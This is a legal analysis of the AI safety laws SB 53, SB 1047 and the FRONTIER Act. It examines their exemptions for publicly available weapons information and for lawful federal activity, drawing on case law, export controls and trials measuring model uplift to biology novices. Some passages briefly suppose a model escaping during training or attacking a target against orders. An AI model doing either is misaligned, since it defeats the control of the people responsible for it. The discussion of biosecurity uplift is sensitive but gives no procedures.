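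*Winter* is less helpful to an AI developer than it may seem. The case concerned readers harmed by errors in a mushroom guide, not strangers harmed by accurate instructions for a weapon. Putnam only distributed other people's words, but a developer trains the system that composes the answer. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine had done in an earlier case by examining a product and giving it a seal of approval. A developer that advertises how carefully it tests for dangerous answers might take on a similar duty.

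*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) went against the publisher. A contract killer in Maryland murdered three people, closely following a manual called *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. For the purposes of its request to dismiss the case, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim that Paladin had aided and abetted murder. Paladin later settled. Anyone could order *Hit Man* by post, but its availability did not protect the publisher. The court relied on Paladin's intent and the detail of the instructions. An AI developer would rarely have that intent, so *Rice* poses a limited threat to developers.

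None of these cases would stop a state from applying SB 53 to public information, because the statute doesn't ban any output or make developers liable for the harm it causes. A stronger constitutional objection concerns forced disclosure. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking the part of a California law on children's online safety that required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce it. The court thought this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. If SB 53 required a developer to plan how to keep its model from repeating lawful books, the developer could make a similar argument. The state would reply that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for regulation. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes.

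The First Amendment protects a first publication as well as a reprint, so free speech does not fully explain why the exemption covers only public information. Earlier publication matters mainly because suppressing a fact that anyone can look up achieves little, which weakens the government's case for a restriction. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to constitutional law, and it is also weaker when a model makes the fact easier to use.

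### Workability

A general-purpose model answers questions about toxins for nurses, farmers and students, and much of what it tells them is in textbooks. Without an exemption for public information, a developer might have to treat repeating a toxicology textbook as a potential catastrophe. This is a more modest complaint than the one opponents of SB 1047 often made, that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejected that claim, pointing out that the bill expressly did not require certainty.

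Even without the exemption, SB 53 would seldom cover the repetition of public information. A textbook paragraph on how nerve agents affect the body is hardly "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, and it would almost never contribute materially to a mass killing. The exemption mostly saves the developer from arguing these points, which has some value because the statute doesn't define "materially contribute". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* suggests that SB 1047 had a similar overlap. Judges were expected to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, and that test would often have excused mere repetition without a special rule for public information.

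The exemption also creates extra work. No register lists everything that is public, so a developer that wants to rely on the exemption has to find a source and compare it with the model's answer. The result can change as soon as a journal publishes a method or a website takes one down. The exemption also fits poorly with how developers usually test models, because it depends on individual pieces of information and the tests measure broad abilities, such as whether a model can help a novice through the steps of making a nerve agent.

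### Charts drawn from government data

Jeppesen publishes charts for pilots based on the landing procedures that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for each airport. Those procedures are public, but courts still held Jeppesen liable when its charts led to crashes.

*Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981) arose from the crash of an airliner on its approach to Las Vegas, which killed everyone on board. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the airline's insurer settled the wrongful-death claims and then sued Jeppesen. The FAA's figures were correct, but Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings that appeared to share a scale, when one scale was five times the other. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was a defective product.

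*Brocklesby v. United States*, a Ninth Circuit case about a crash near Cold Bay, Alaska (Beezer, 1985), went further. This time the alleged defect was in the government's own procedure. Jeppesen argued that it was unfair to hold it strictly liable for accurately republishing a government regulation. *Spatial Products* (2008), a summary on a blog about mapping law, quotes the court's answer that the charts were "more than just a republication" of the government's text. Jeppesen had turned text into graphics and represented that each chart contained all the necessary information. It also instructed employees in its production manual to research every procedure, so it had some ability to catch the error.

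The government had agreed to reimburse Jeppesen for any part of the judgment that rested on the publication of government data. Jeppesen sued to recover the full amount, but the government disputed how much of the blame belonged to its data. Futey, in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, records the government's position that the jury had not found that the judgment rested on publishing that data. Federal aviation rules now let a publisher claim reimbursement if it is held liable for accurately depicting a defective FAA procedure. The rules shift the cost to the agency that made the mistake, but victims can still sue the publisher.

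These cases suggest that a company can be responsible for what it makes out of public data. *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers*, an article on the liability of chart publishers, warns that correctly portraying government information may not be a sufficient defence if the scale, graphics or symbols mislead a navigator. A model that turns a scattered literature into a clear procedure does something comparable. The exemption in SB 53, by contrast, applies regardless of the developer's ability to notice the danger.

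The analogy has limits, though, because Jeppesen's charts failed its customers, the pilots who relied on them, while a model that gives a terrorist a working recipe has not failed in that sense. In *Winter*, Judge Sneed compared a chart to a compass, and perhaps to software that does not produce the result for which it was designed. He compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass, which he called "pure thought and expression". A chatbot is software whose product is expression, so neither comparison fits it well.

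Strict liability also suits mass-produced goods better than individual advice. In an earlier decision against Jeppesen, which *Spatial Products* also quotes, the court stressed the mass production and marketing of the charts and said that data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements" might not be a product. A chatbot's answer to one user's problem could be closer to such a service. The developer might then escape strict liability for the help that goes furthest beyond what a library book offers, although it could still be sued for carelessness.

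### Teaching people to make weapons

Federal criminal law can punish people for sharing dangerous instructions whether or not the instructions are secret. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such information to a particular person while knowing that the person intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

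The section has no general exemption for public material. Congress enacted it in 1999, two years after the Justice Department reported that bomb-making instructions were already easy to find in print and online. A man can therefore commit the crime by photocopying a page from a library book for a friend who he knows plans to bomb a courthouse. A chemistry teacher who explains the same page to a class does not violate the section unless she has the criminal intent or knowledge it requires.

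SB 53's exemption takes no account of the user's purpose, even though a chatbot often receives information about that purpose that the author of a book never has. If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill a crowd of people, and the chatbot gives him a published recipe, the exemption applies just as it would if a student had asked. Section 842(p) would probably not reach the developer either, because no employee would normally know about the conversation, and it is doubtful that a court would treat a model's processing of the user's words as the company's knowledge.

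### The "published" exclusion in export controls

US export controls contain the closest parallel to the public-information exemption. The Export Administration Regulations require licences to export certain commercial technology that has military uses. They do not apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Books in open libraries, papers at public conferences and files on free websites can count as published.

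The exclusion exists for two main reasons. Requiring scientists to get the government's permission before they publish would raise serious First Amendment problems, and refusing a licence for a journal article achieves nothing if the foreign buyer can read the journal. Both reasons also apply to AI safety law, but the first matters less there because SB 53 does not require permission to release a model.

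Export law also treats some published material as too useful to exempt. Since 2020, the regulations have controlled computer files for making firearms even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A written description of the same gun part can count as published, but the regulations treat the file differently because it lets a machine do the skilled work.

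The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military equipment, generally do not control information in the public domain. But an American who helps a foreigner design or build a military item is providing a "defense service" and needs government approval, even if all the information involved is public. For example, an engineer may mail a published textbook on missile guidance to a foreign company, but she needs approval to help the company apply it.

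In 1979 a federal judge applied similar reasoning to publication when he temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews, but the judge thought the article was dangerous partly because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the judge's reasoning, and it remains a weak precedent.

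### Repetition and tailored help

The exemption is well justified when a user asks for a passage from a published manual and the model supplies it, because all three reasons for the exemption apply. The model adds little to what the user could have found, the output resembles a reprint, and a developer could not sensibly plan for every dangerous paragraph in print.

The case for the exemption is much weaker if the user describes a failed batch and the equipment in his garage, and the model works out what went wrong. Every chemical fact in the reply may be in print, but the user could not have found the diagnosis in a library. The speech argument is also weaker, at least if the user has revealed what the product is for, because *Rice* and section 842(p) both allow liability for people who knowingly help a criminal. Covering such help would be workable, since a developer can test whether its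 model can help a novice correct mistakes, and the test doesn't require tracing each fact to a source.

SB 53's wording leaves some room for this distinction. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "assistance" with a weapon, but the exemption refers only to "information". A court could hold that coaching is more than the information it contains, though the statute doesn't require that reading.

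## Does the exemption cover dangerous help that a model assembles from public sources?

A model can give dangerous help using only published information, by collecting it from scattered papers, discarding the errors and applying the rest to a user's problem. SB 53 probably does not exempt most such help, because no public source contains it in a similar form. SB 1047 would have exempted more of it, and the FRONTIER Act may leave it uncovered in a different way. But the developer makes the first judgement under each law, and researchers have only begun to measure how much danger such help adds.

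### What each law compares the answer with

Under SB 1047's ordinary-person test, public sources could include small models but not covered models. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also excluded any "covered model derivative", meaning a copy of a covered model, including one that someone had fine-tuned or combined with other software.

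A small model trained on a covered model's answers would still have counted as a source, because it is not a copy of the covered model. Companies often train small models on the answers of large ones, so an ability that first appeared in a covered model could have become publicly accessible through a small one.

SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not specify how closely a public source must match an answer to have a "substantially similar form". The word "form" must add a requirement, since legislators could have stopped at "publicly accessible". A translation of a public manual probably has a substantially similar form because it keeps the manual's content and order, but a two-page plan drawn from forty papers probably does not. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exempt output as "in substantially the same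 form as a publicly available source". California courts may consult such an analysis when a statute is ambiguous, and this one suggests comparing the model's answer with an actual document.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether to compare a model's whole answer with public sources or each fact separately. Comparing whole answers fits the text better, because an isolated fact hardly has a form to compare. Suppose a summary contains 40 facts from 25 papers, and no paper contains more than 5 of them. A developer might prefer to compare fact by fact, since all 40 are public and the whole summary would then be exempt. If the summary is compared as a whole, the exemption does not apply, because no source contains anything like it.

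The exemption also refers to "a source", where SB 1047 had "sources". The singular is only weak evidence that one document must contain everything, because California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, and federal law has a similar rule. A developer could reply that the 25 papers together are the source, but it would still have to explain how they are similar in form to one short summary.

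SB 53 exempts only "information", but it is hard to argue that this excludes all interactive help, because a chatbot's help reaches the user as text, and text is information. If help could never count as information, the exemption would remove almost nothing from the weapons item, and courts avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. A more workable reading would exempt providing information but not applying it to a user's situation. The requirement of a similar form gives nearly the same result, since advice fitted to one person's equipment rarely has a public counterpart.

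Neither argument matters much when a model acts by itself. If an autonomous agent breaks into a hospital's computers with attack code that anyone can download, the danger comes from the agent's conduct and not only from information it outputs, so the code's public origin should not make the attack exempt.

### Help from other models under the FRONTIER Act

In the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the exemption doesn't count foundation models as sources, but the weapons item's "not publicly available" condition has no such limit. If a new frontier model coaches users no better than a free open-weight model, its developer could therefore argue that the weapons item doesn't cover the coaching. Courts often presume that drafters who include a limit in one clause and omit it from another do so deliberately, which supports the developer's argument.

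The argument has two weaknesses. It gives the words "other than a foundation model" little effect, because public information matters most to the weapons item. Taken literally, it also means that a model's own help becomes publicly available on the day its developer releases the model to everyone, so no model on general release could ever meet the weapons item. A court would have to add some limit. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan has "assistance not otherwise publicly available", and "otherwise" at least implies a source other than the model under review. It does not settle whether another company's model can be that source.

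The federal wording is also stricter than SB 53's because it does not require the help to be "expert-level". If a model gives unpublished advice that any competent technician could have given, the federal bill's weapons item covers it, but SB 53's may not.

### Four kinds of output

The table below applies the three texts to four outputs, assuming that each output concerns one of the listed weapons and could contribute materially to a mass killing. The results are predictions, because no court appears to have interpreted any of these clauses.

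| Output | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact repeated from a textbook | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get the textbook | Exempt | Exempt, and probably outside the weapons item as well |
| A summary of facts scattered across many papers | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information, perhaps from a smaller model | Probably not exempt, unless someone has published a similar review | Probably not exempt, but perhaps outside the weapons item if a free model gives a similar summary |
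| Troubleshooting fitted to one user's failed experiment | Probably excluded only if a smaller model would give the same diagnosis | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt, but perhaps outside the weapons item if a free model gives the same diagnosis |
| A new design | Not excluded, unless a smaller model would give the same design | Not exempt | Not exempt, but perhaps outside the weapons item if a free model gives the same design |

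A fact from a textbook is the easiest case for the exemption, though small additions by the model can change that. A book may list twelve methods without recommending any. If a model tells a user that only the seventh will work with his equipment, it has added non-public advice to a public list.

The summary is the hardest case under SB 53. Much depends on whether a comparable review already exists and how closely the summary has to match it. If a published review covers 30 of the model's 40 facts in much the same order, a court could call the two substantially similar. But counting shared facts is a poor guide to danger, because the other 10 might make the difference between failure and success.

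To claim the exemption for troubleshooting help, a developer would look for a public guide to common faults. Suppose the guide lists 30 possible causes of a failed experiment, and the model tells a user which one explains the photograph he has uploaded. The guide doesn't contain that diagnosis, even though it lists the cause. Under SB 1047, the question would instead have been whether a smaller model could have read the photograph just as well, and the answer would have changed as better small models were released.

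A new design falls outside the exemption almost by definition, since nobody has published it. OpenAI reports that it worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. Over several rounds of experiments, the model proposed a mechanism that OpenAI describes as novel. The experiment had nothing to do with weapons and does not show that a model could design one, but it suggests that the category in the last row of the table is more than theoretical. A developer might still argue that a new design is made of known parts and is therefore exempt, since nearly every invention combines things that people had already published.

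### Text that a model wrote and someone posted

Suppose a company releases a model in March, a user posts one of its dangerous answers on a forum in April, and in June a rival releases a model that gives the same answer. The rival cites the forum as its public source.

The ordinary meaning of "source" favours the rival, because people can get the answer from the forum, which is not a foundation model. But SB 53 requires the information to be "otherwise" accessible, and the answer is on the forum only because a foundation model produced it. Counting the forum would also let a developer easily evade the limit on foundation models by publishing its own model's answers in a research paper or public dataset and then citing the publication.

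A test based on the text's origin would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote an unsigned web page. Many documents also have mixed origins. If a scientist uses a model to draft a review, checks every claim and publishes the result in a journal, it would be odd to treat the journal as a foundation model. Courts might count text that a person has independently checked and published, but not model answers that somebody has merely copied. The statute contains no such test, so a developer that finds a convenient page of uncertain origin will probably assume that a person wrote it.

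The March model's answer was not public when the company released the model, so the danger was not exempt then. If the forum post counts as public information, the danger becomes exempt in April because of the model's own output. The company could then drop the danger from the next version of its safety framework, even though the post has made the answer available to more people. The word "otherwise" gives a court a good reason to reject that result.

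### Nuclear weapons and the open literature

In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether physicists could design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The physicists it hired had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons work. After more than two years, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

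The experiment is evidence that skilled people can make substantial progress with public sources. But the physicists still needed years to find the relevant literature, understand it and combine it into a plan, even though all of it was available on the first day. A model that cut those years to weeks would greatly increase the danger without revealing any unpublished facts. Under a fact-by-fact reading of SB 53, its help would be exempt.

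The experiment is weak evidence of what amateurs could do, because its participants were trained physicists. They also had help they could not have found in a library. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test, and laboratory specialists told them what the result would have been. They did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979), the case over *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, raised the same problem as the summary in the table. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized nation with scientists and money develop the weapon faster. Time saved is irrelevant under SB 53's exemption, but a court could consider it when deciding whether a model contributed materially to a disaster.

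During the case, a researcher for the defence found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. The government replied that it had declassified the report by mistake, and the judge refused to lift his order. SB 53 has no exception for mistakes, so if an agency accidentally posts a secret manual and a model repeats it, the manual appears to count as a public source for as long as people can access it.

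### Laboratory evidence on novices

Trials that compare people with access to a model to people with only the internet are fairly well suited to the legal problem, because both groups can consult the same public sources.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive, stood in for parts of the work of building a virus. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters turned off.

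The main measure was success at all three central tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not support the claim that models make novices dangerous, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect.

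Other results from the trial favour the models. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks, and they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with a model, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

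The task of keeping cells alive is the most useful for interpreting the exemption. In the model group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The models gave participants clear step-by-step instructions for this task, and such instructions are not secret, so the result suggests that repackaging public knowledge can help a beginner. In another task, which involved choosing materials for altering DNA, the models often recommended the wrong ones and the advantage disappeared.

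The trial cannot show which part of the models' help gave participants an advantage, because they could use all of it at once. The models selected and explained sources, diagnosed problems and perhaps offered unpublished ideas. A third group, given a printed guide written by a model but no access to a model, would have helped separate the effect of information from that of coaching. If this group did as well as the participants who used a model, the assembled information would explain the advantage; otherwise, interactive coaching would explain at least part of it. The researchers also excluded the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and warn against treating their results as a worst case.

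Forecasters had expected much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rate for the central tasks was 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. Both figures were far too high. A developer that relies on its staff's intuition about what a model adds to public sources could make an equally large mistake, in either direction.

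### Tests of knowledge and planning

Models have a much larger effect when the work is done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with the internet alone. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models.

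These results suggest that a model does more than repeat what a determined person could find online. The control group could search the same web, often for hours, and still did much worse. In one set of tasks the researchers gave novices the main published paper, and they note that this probably reduced the advantage a model could provide. If so, models help partly by finding the right source and partly by explaining it. But correct answers alone are not enough to make a weapon. The study also doesn't show how many of the models' answers closely matched a public document, and SB 53's exemption depends on such a match.

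Models also do well without a human partner. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting problems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in their own specialties. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that this result was the reason for asking whether novices would benefit in practice. The test shows that a model can give the third kind of output in the table, a diagnosis of a failed experiment, when the question already contains the right details. A novice may not know which details to supply, or may spoil the experiment again while following good advice.

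Performance on troubleshooting also varies between tests. In OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report released with the model), an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8 per cent on a test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures, while human experts scored 54 per cent. A court could not infer from a single score that a model's coaching is "expert-level assistance".

### Skilled users and the 2026 models

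Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices because they can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and act on good ones. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further, saying in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This matters for the exemption because well-resourced attackers can already get and understand the published literature. If a model still helps them significantly, it must be doing more than handing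 over documents. It may be saving them time, catching their errors or choosing between methods, and none of this help is likely to be publicly available in a substantially similar form.

The statement is a company's judgement about its own model, not an outside measurement, and it does not show that the help came from public material. It does show why the exemption should not be confused with a threshold for novel weapons, because help with a known weapon can take a new form even if it relies only on facts that were already known.

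No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public yet. The most recent planning trial is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November while preparing to release a model called Beam. Participants wrote plans for reconstructing a virus but did not carry them out, and assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a successful one would need. Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and treated the comparison as evidence of Beam's marginal risk.

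Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledged that the sample was small, one result was extreme and the findings were not statistically significant. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and a comparison between two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials may be more informative.

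The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline matters legally because a developer could not use that baseline under SB 53 but might be able to under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose 10 in 100 novices write a good plan with the internet alone, 30 with the existing model and 31 with the new one. The new model then helps 1 more novice in 100 than the existing model does, but 21 more than the internet alone. Its developer would much prefer the FRONTIER Act's wording, if courts accept that it allows an existing model as the baseline.

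### When the developer judges its own case

Arguably, the gap in SB 53 is small because the law exempts little beyond textbook answers. The exemption covers information in a form that the public can already get, while the help that seems most dangerous involves selection, diagnosis and invention. Large developers also test for those abilities directly. A company that finds its model can guide a novice through a whole process will have trouble tracing that ability to one public document.

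The problem with this reading is that the company applies it to its own model. Suppose its testers report that 40 in 100 novices produce a workable plan with the model, compared with 20 in 100 with the internet. A colleague then finds a public source for each step in the plans, and the company decides that the danger is exempt. This is a mistake, because the company should have compared the model's answer as a whole with public sources, rather than checking each fact separately. But SB 53 does not require the company to record the sources it relied on, so an outsider who never sees the test could not identify the mistake.

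In that example the company's own result is good evidence against it. If the exemption covered everything the model did, it would be hard to explain why people with the same public sources did so much worse. But a result of 20 in 100 for both groups would not prove that the exemption applies, because the model might have given unpublished help that these novices could not use. Companies therefore have some reason to avoid large trials, since a good trial can undermine a claim to the exemption but can never fully establish it.

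The company takes some legal risk if it leaves a danger out of its framework because it wrongly considers the danger exempt. SB 53's good-faith excuse covers false statements but not such omissions. The attorney general could seek a penalty, though the company would have a reasonable defence because the meaning of "substantially similar form" is uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act would let others check a developer's claim to the exemption. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, and could perhaps require developers to document the public sources behind a claimed exemption. The independent organisations that assess very large developers could also see the unredacted test results. An assessor would have to decide for itself which dangers count as catastrophic before weighing them against a model's benefits, so it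 could reject a company's fact-by-fact comparison. It would still have to interpret the exemption's unsettled wording and address the argument that help from a free model is already publicly available.

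## Why do the laws leave out lawful activity of the federal government?

The US Constitution limits what a state can require of federal agencies, which gives California, New York and Illinois a reason to leave federal activity out of their safety laws. That limit does not bind Congress, so the identical clause in the FRONTIER Act needs a different justification. The legislative record does little to explain either exemption. *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly's floor vote, gives no reason for the exemption. It quotes a letter in which three industry groups worried that sensitive information might leak from the state's Office of Emergency Services, but their concern was about secrecy in general rather than government use of models.

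### What states may not do to federal agencies

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. Later courts developed the doctrine from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the Baltimore branch of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. The Court reasoned that a state with the power to tax a federal institution could destroy it.

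*Hancock v. Train* (1976) concerned direct regulation. Kentucky required anyone who ran a source of air pollution to get a state permit, and it sued when Army posts and other federal facilities refused to apply. The Supreme Court held that they did not need permits, because Congress can subject federal facilities to state regulation only if it does so clearly, and the Clean Air Act did not clearly require them to get permits. Congress amended the act the following year to add that requirement.

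In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that discriminated against the federal government and its contractors. Private contractors are cleaning up Hanford, a site in Washington State where the federal government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The law made it easier for sick Hanford workers to claim compensation, but only if they worked directly or indirectly for the federal government. The government and its contractors therefore bore costs that other employers did not.

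Under these cases, California could not order the Air Force to file a safety report before using a frontier model, or require extra audits only from developers that sell to the Pentagon. SB 53 does neither, since it applies to developers regardless of who their customers are. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a statute provides otherwise. California could therefore probably have required developers to plan for disasters involving federal use of their models, so the exemption seems broader than the Constitution requires.

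The legislature still had reason to include the exemption. If SB 53 required a developer to explain how it would reduce the risk of mass deaths from air strikes, the obvious way would be to restrict what the Air Force could do with the model. The Justice Department would then argue that California was regulating the Air Force through its supplier. A similar argument succeeded in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California's ban on private detention centres was probably unconstitutional as applied to federal immigration detention. The argument would be weaker against SB 53, which bans nothing, but the exemption spares the state from having to litigate it.

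SB 53 also has a general clause, section 5(e), that makes the act inapplicable where federal law preempts it. Federal law would have prevailed in those cases even without an exemption, so the exemption for lawful federal activity matters most where the Constitution would have allowed California to act.

### Why Congress might want the same clause

Congress can bind federal agencies, as it did when it made them follow state pollution rules. The most likely explanation for the FRONTIER Act's clause is that the drafters copied California's. There are also independent arguments for the clause.

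One reason is secrecy, because a developer that assessed the dangers of a classified weapons programme would create documents that outsiders might see. But the House of Representatives text already protects much of this information. A developer may delay publishing a transparency report on a model that it supplies under national-security confidentiality, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and it may redact published documents to protect national security. These provisions keep the information from the public but still let an official read it, whereas under the exemption the developer does not have to assess the danger at all.

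Secrecy is a stronger argument for the exemption in the case of the independent organisations that would assess very large developers. They could see unredacted records, and the bill lets developers impose security protocols on them only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The equivalent provision for annual auditors expressly mentions national security. But Congress could fix the omission by adding those two words, without exempting any danger from the bill.

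Another argument for the exemption is that it protects military command. Without it, the Secretary of Commerce could disrupt a lawful military operation by ordering a developer to suspend a model the military was relying on. The President could overrule or dismiss the Secretary, but perhaps not before the operation suffered. The exemption only partly solves this problem, because the Secretary could still suspend the same model on the grounds that it might carry out cyberattacks on its own. The military could then lose access too, unless the Secretary limited the order to other users.

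Supporters could also point out that federal agencies already answer to inspectors general and congressional committees and follow their own rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act likewise excludes military uses. But an agency's overseers supervise the agency, while the developer trained the model and usually knows most about how it fails. Separate oversight of the Army is therefore a stronger reason to spare the Army from filing reports with the Commerce Department than to excuse the Army's supplier from studying its own product.

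### What counts as "lawful"

Limiting the exemption to lawful activity fits the constitutional reason for it, because federal officials who exceed their authority have a much weaker claim to immunity from state law. But neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies who decides whether an activity is lawful.

In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether a federal activity is lawful. Its safety framework has to deal with foreseeable risks, so the developer must predict whether future federal operations will be legal, even though the government may have classified both the operations and the legal advice behind them. Most developers will assume that a federal customer obeys the law, and courts start with a similar presumption about public officials. If California's attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgment, a judge might have to rule on the legality of a missile strike,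 for example, to decide a case about the developer's safety framework. Judges try to avoid such questions, and the government could refuse to disclose secret evidence.

A court's ruling on whether the activity was lawful may also come too late to be useful. Suppose a federal operation using a model kills 60 people in a way that otherwise meets SB 53's definition. The developer considers the operation lawful and reports nothing, but two years later a federal court finds it was illegal, which means the exemption never applied. The developer could argue that its 15 days to report began only when the court ruled, because it had not discovered a reportable incident before then.

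A supplier's disapproval does not make a use unlawful. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic questioned how the military was using its AI in 2026. An agency that breaks a company's terms of use may still be acting lawfully, because "lawful" most naturally refers to public law, such as the Constitution, federal statutes and the laws of war. A company might argue that a breach of contract is also unlawful, but few developers would want to, because the argument would increase their own duties.

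Carelessness is harder to classify. If air traffic controllers adopt a model with proper authority and then ignore its known faults, Congress has authorised the activity, but the controllers are carrying it out negligently. A court could treat the activity as lawful or look at each careless act separately. SB 53's rule of liberal construction gives California's courts some reason to choose the second approach, but the FRONTIER Act has no such rule.

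### What counts as "activity of the federal government"

State activity is not exempt, so the result can depend on who is in command. The governor normally commands California's National Guard, but the President can call its members into federal service. If a Guard unit uses a model to direct drones, the exemption applies only while the President is in command, even if the soldiers, the drones and the model stay the same. In a joint operation with the British air force, only the American part would be exempt, and it might be impossible to tell which part caused the deaths.

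It is less clear how the exemption applies to contractors. When Air Force officers run a model bought from a company, the activity is plainly the government's, but the company's employees are not part of the government when they run it for the Air Force, and the exemption does not mention activity "on behalf of" the government. The legislators could have mentioned federal contracts in the exemption, as they did elsewhere in SB 53.

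A reasonable test is whether the government ordered the particular act. *Hencely*, a lawsuit against a military contractor, supports this test by analogy. The Court distinguished conduct that "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision", in the words of the summary, from conduct that the military had neither ordered nor authorised. Under that test, a contractor that runs a model exactly as the Air Force instructs is carrying out federal activity, but if it disables a required safeguard to save money, the danger comes from its own conduct.

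If a company trains a model for an agency, the training is probably not federal activity, even if the agency pays for it. SB 53 covers risks from a company's own development of a model, and training a model in the company's own data centre is development. If the model escapes during training, the agency's contract should not make the danger exempt. The result might be different if government scientists directed the training on government computers. An agency that did all the work itself probably would not be a "frontier developer", because a frontier developer must be a "person" and courts usually presume that this word in a statute does not include the government.

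The exemption also requires the risk to come "from" the government's activity. When an officer orders a lawful strike and the model carries it out, the risk comes from the government's decision. But if the model attacks a different target against orders, the risk seems to come from the model. If the exemption covered that case too, a developer could ignore the risk of losing control of its model whenever the customer was a federal agency.

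### Conflicts with federal contracts

A separate clause, section 5(d) of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), says that the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This clause can suspend any duty in the act, but only if the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract. The exemption for lawful federal activity applies whether or not there is a contract.

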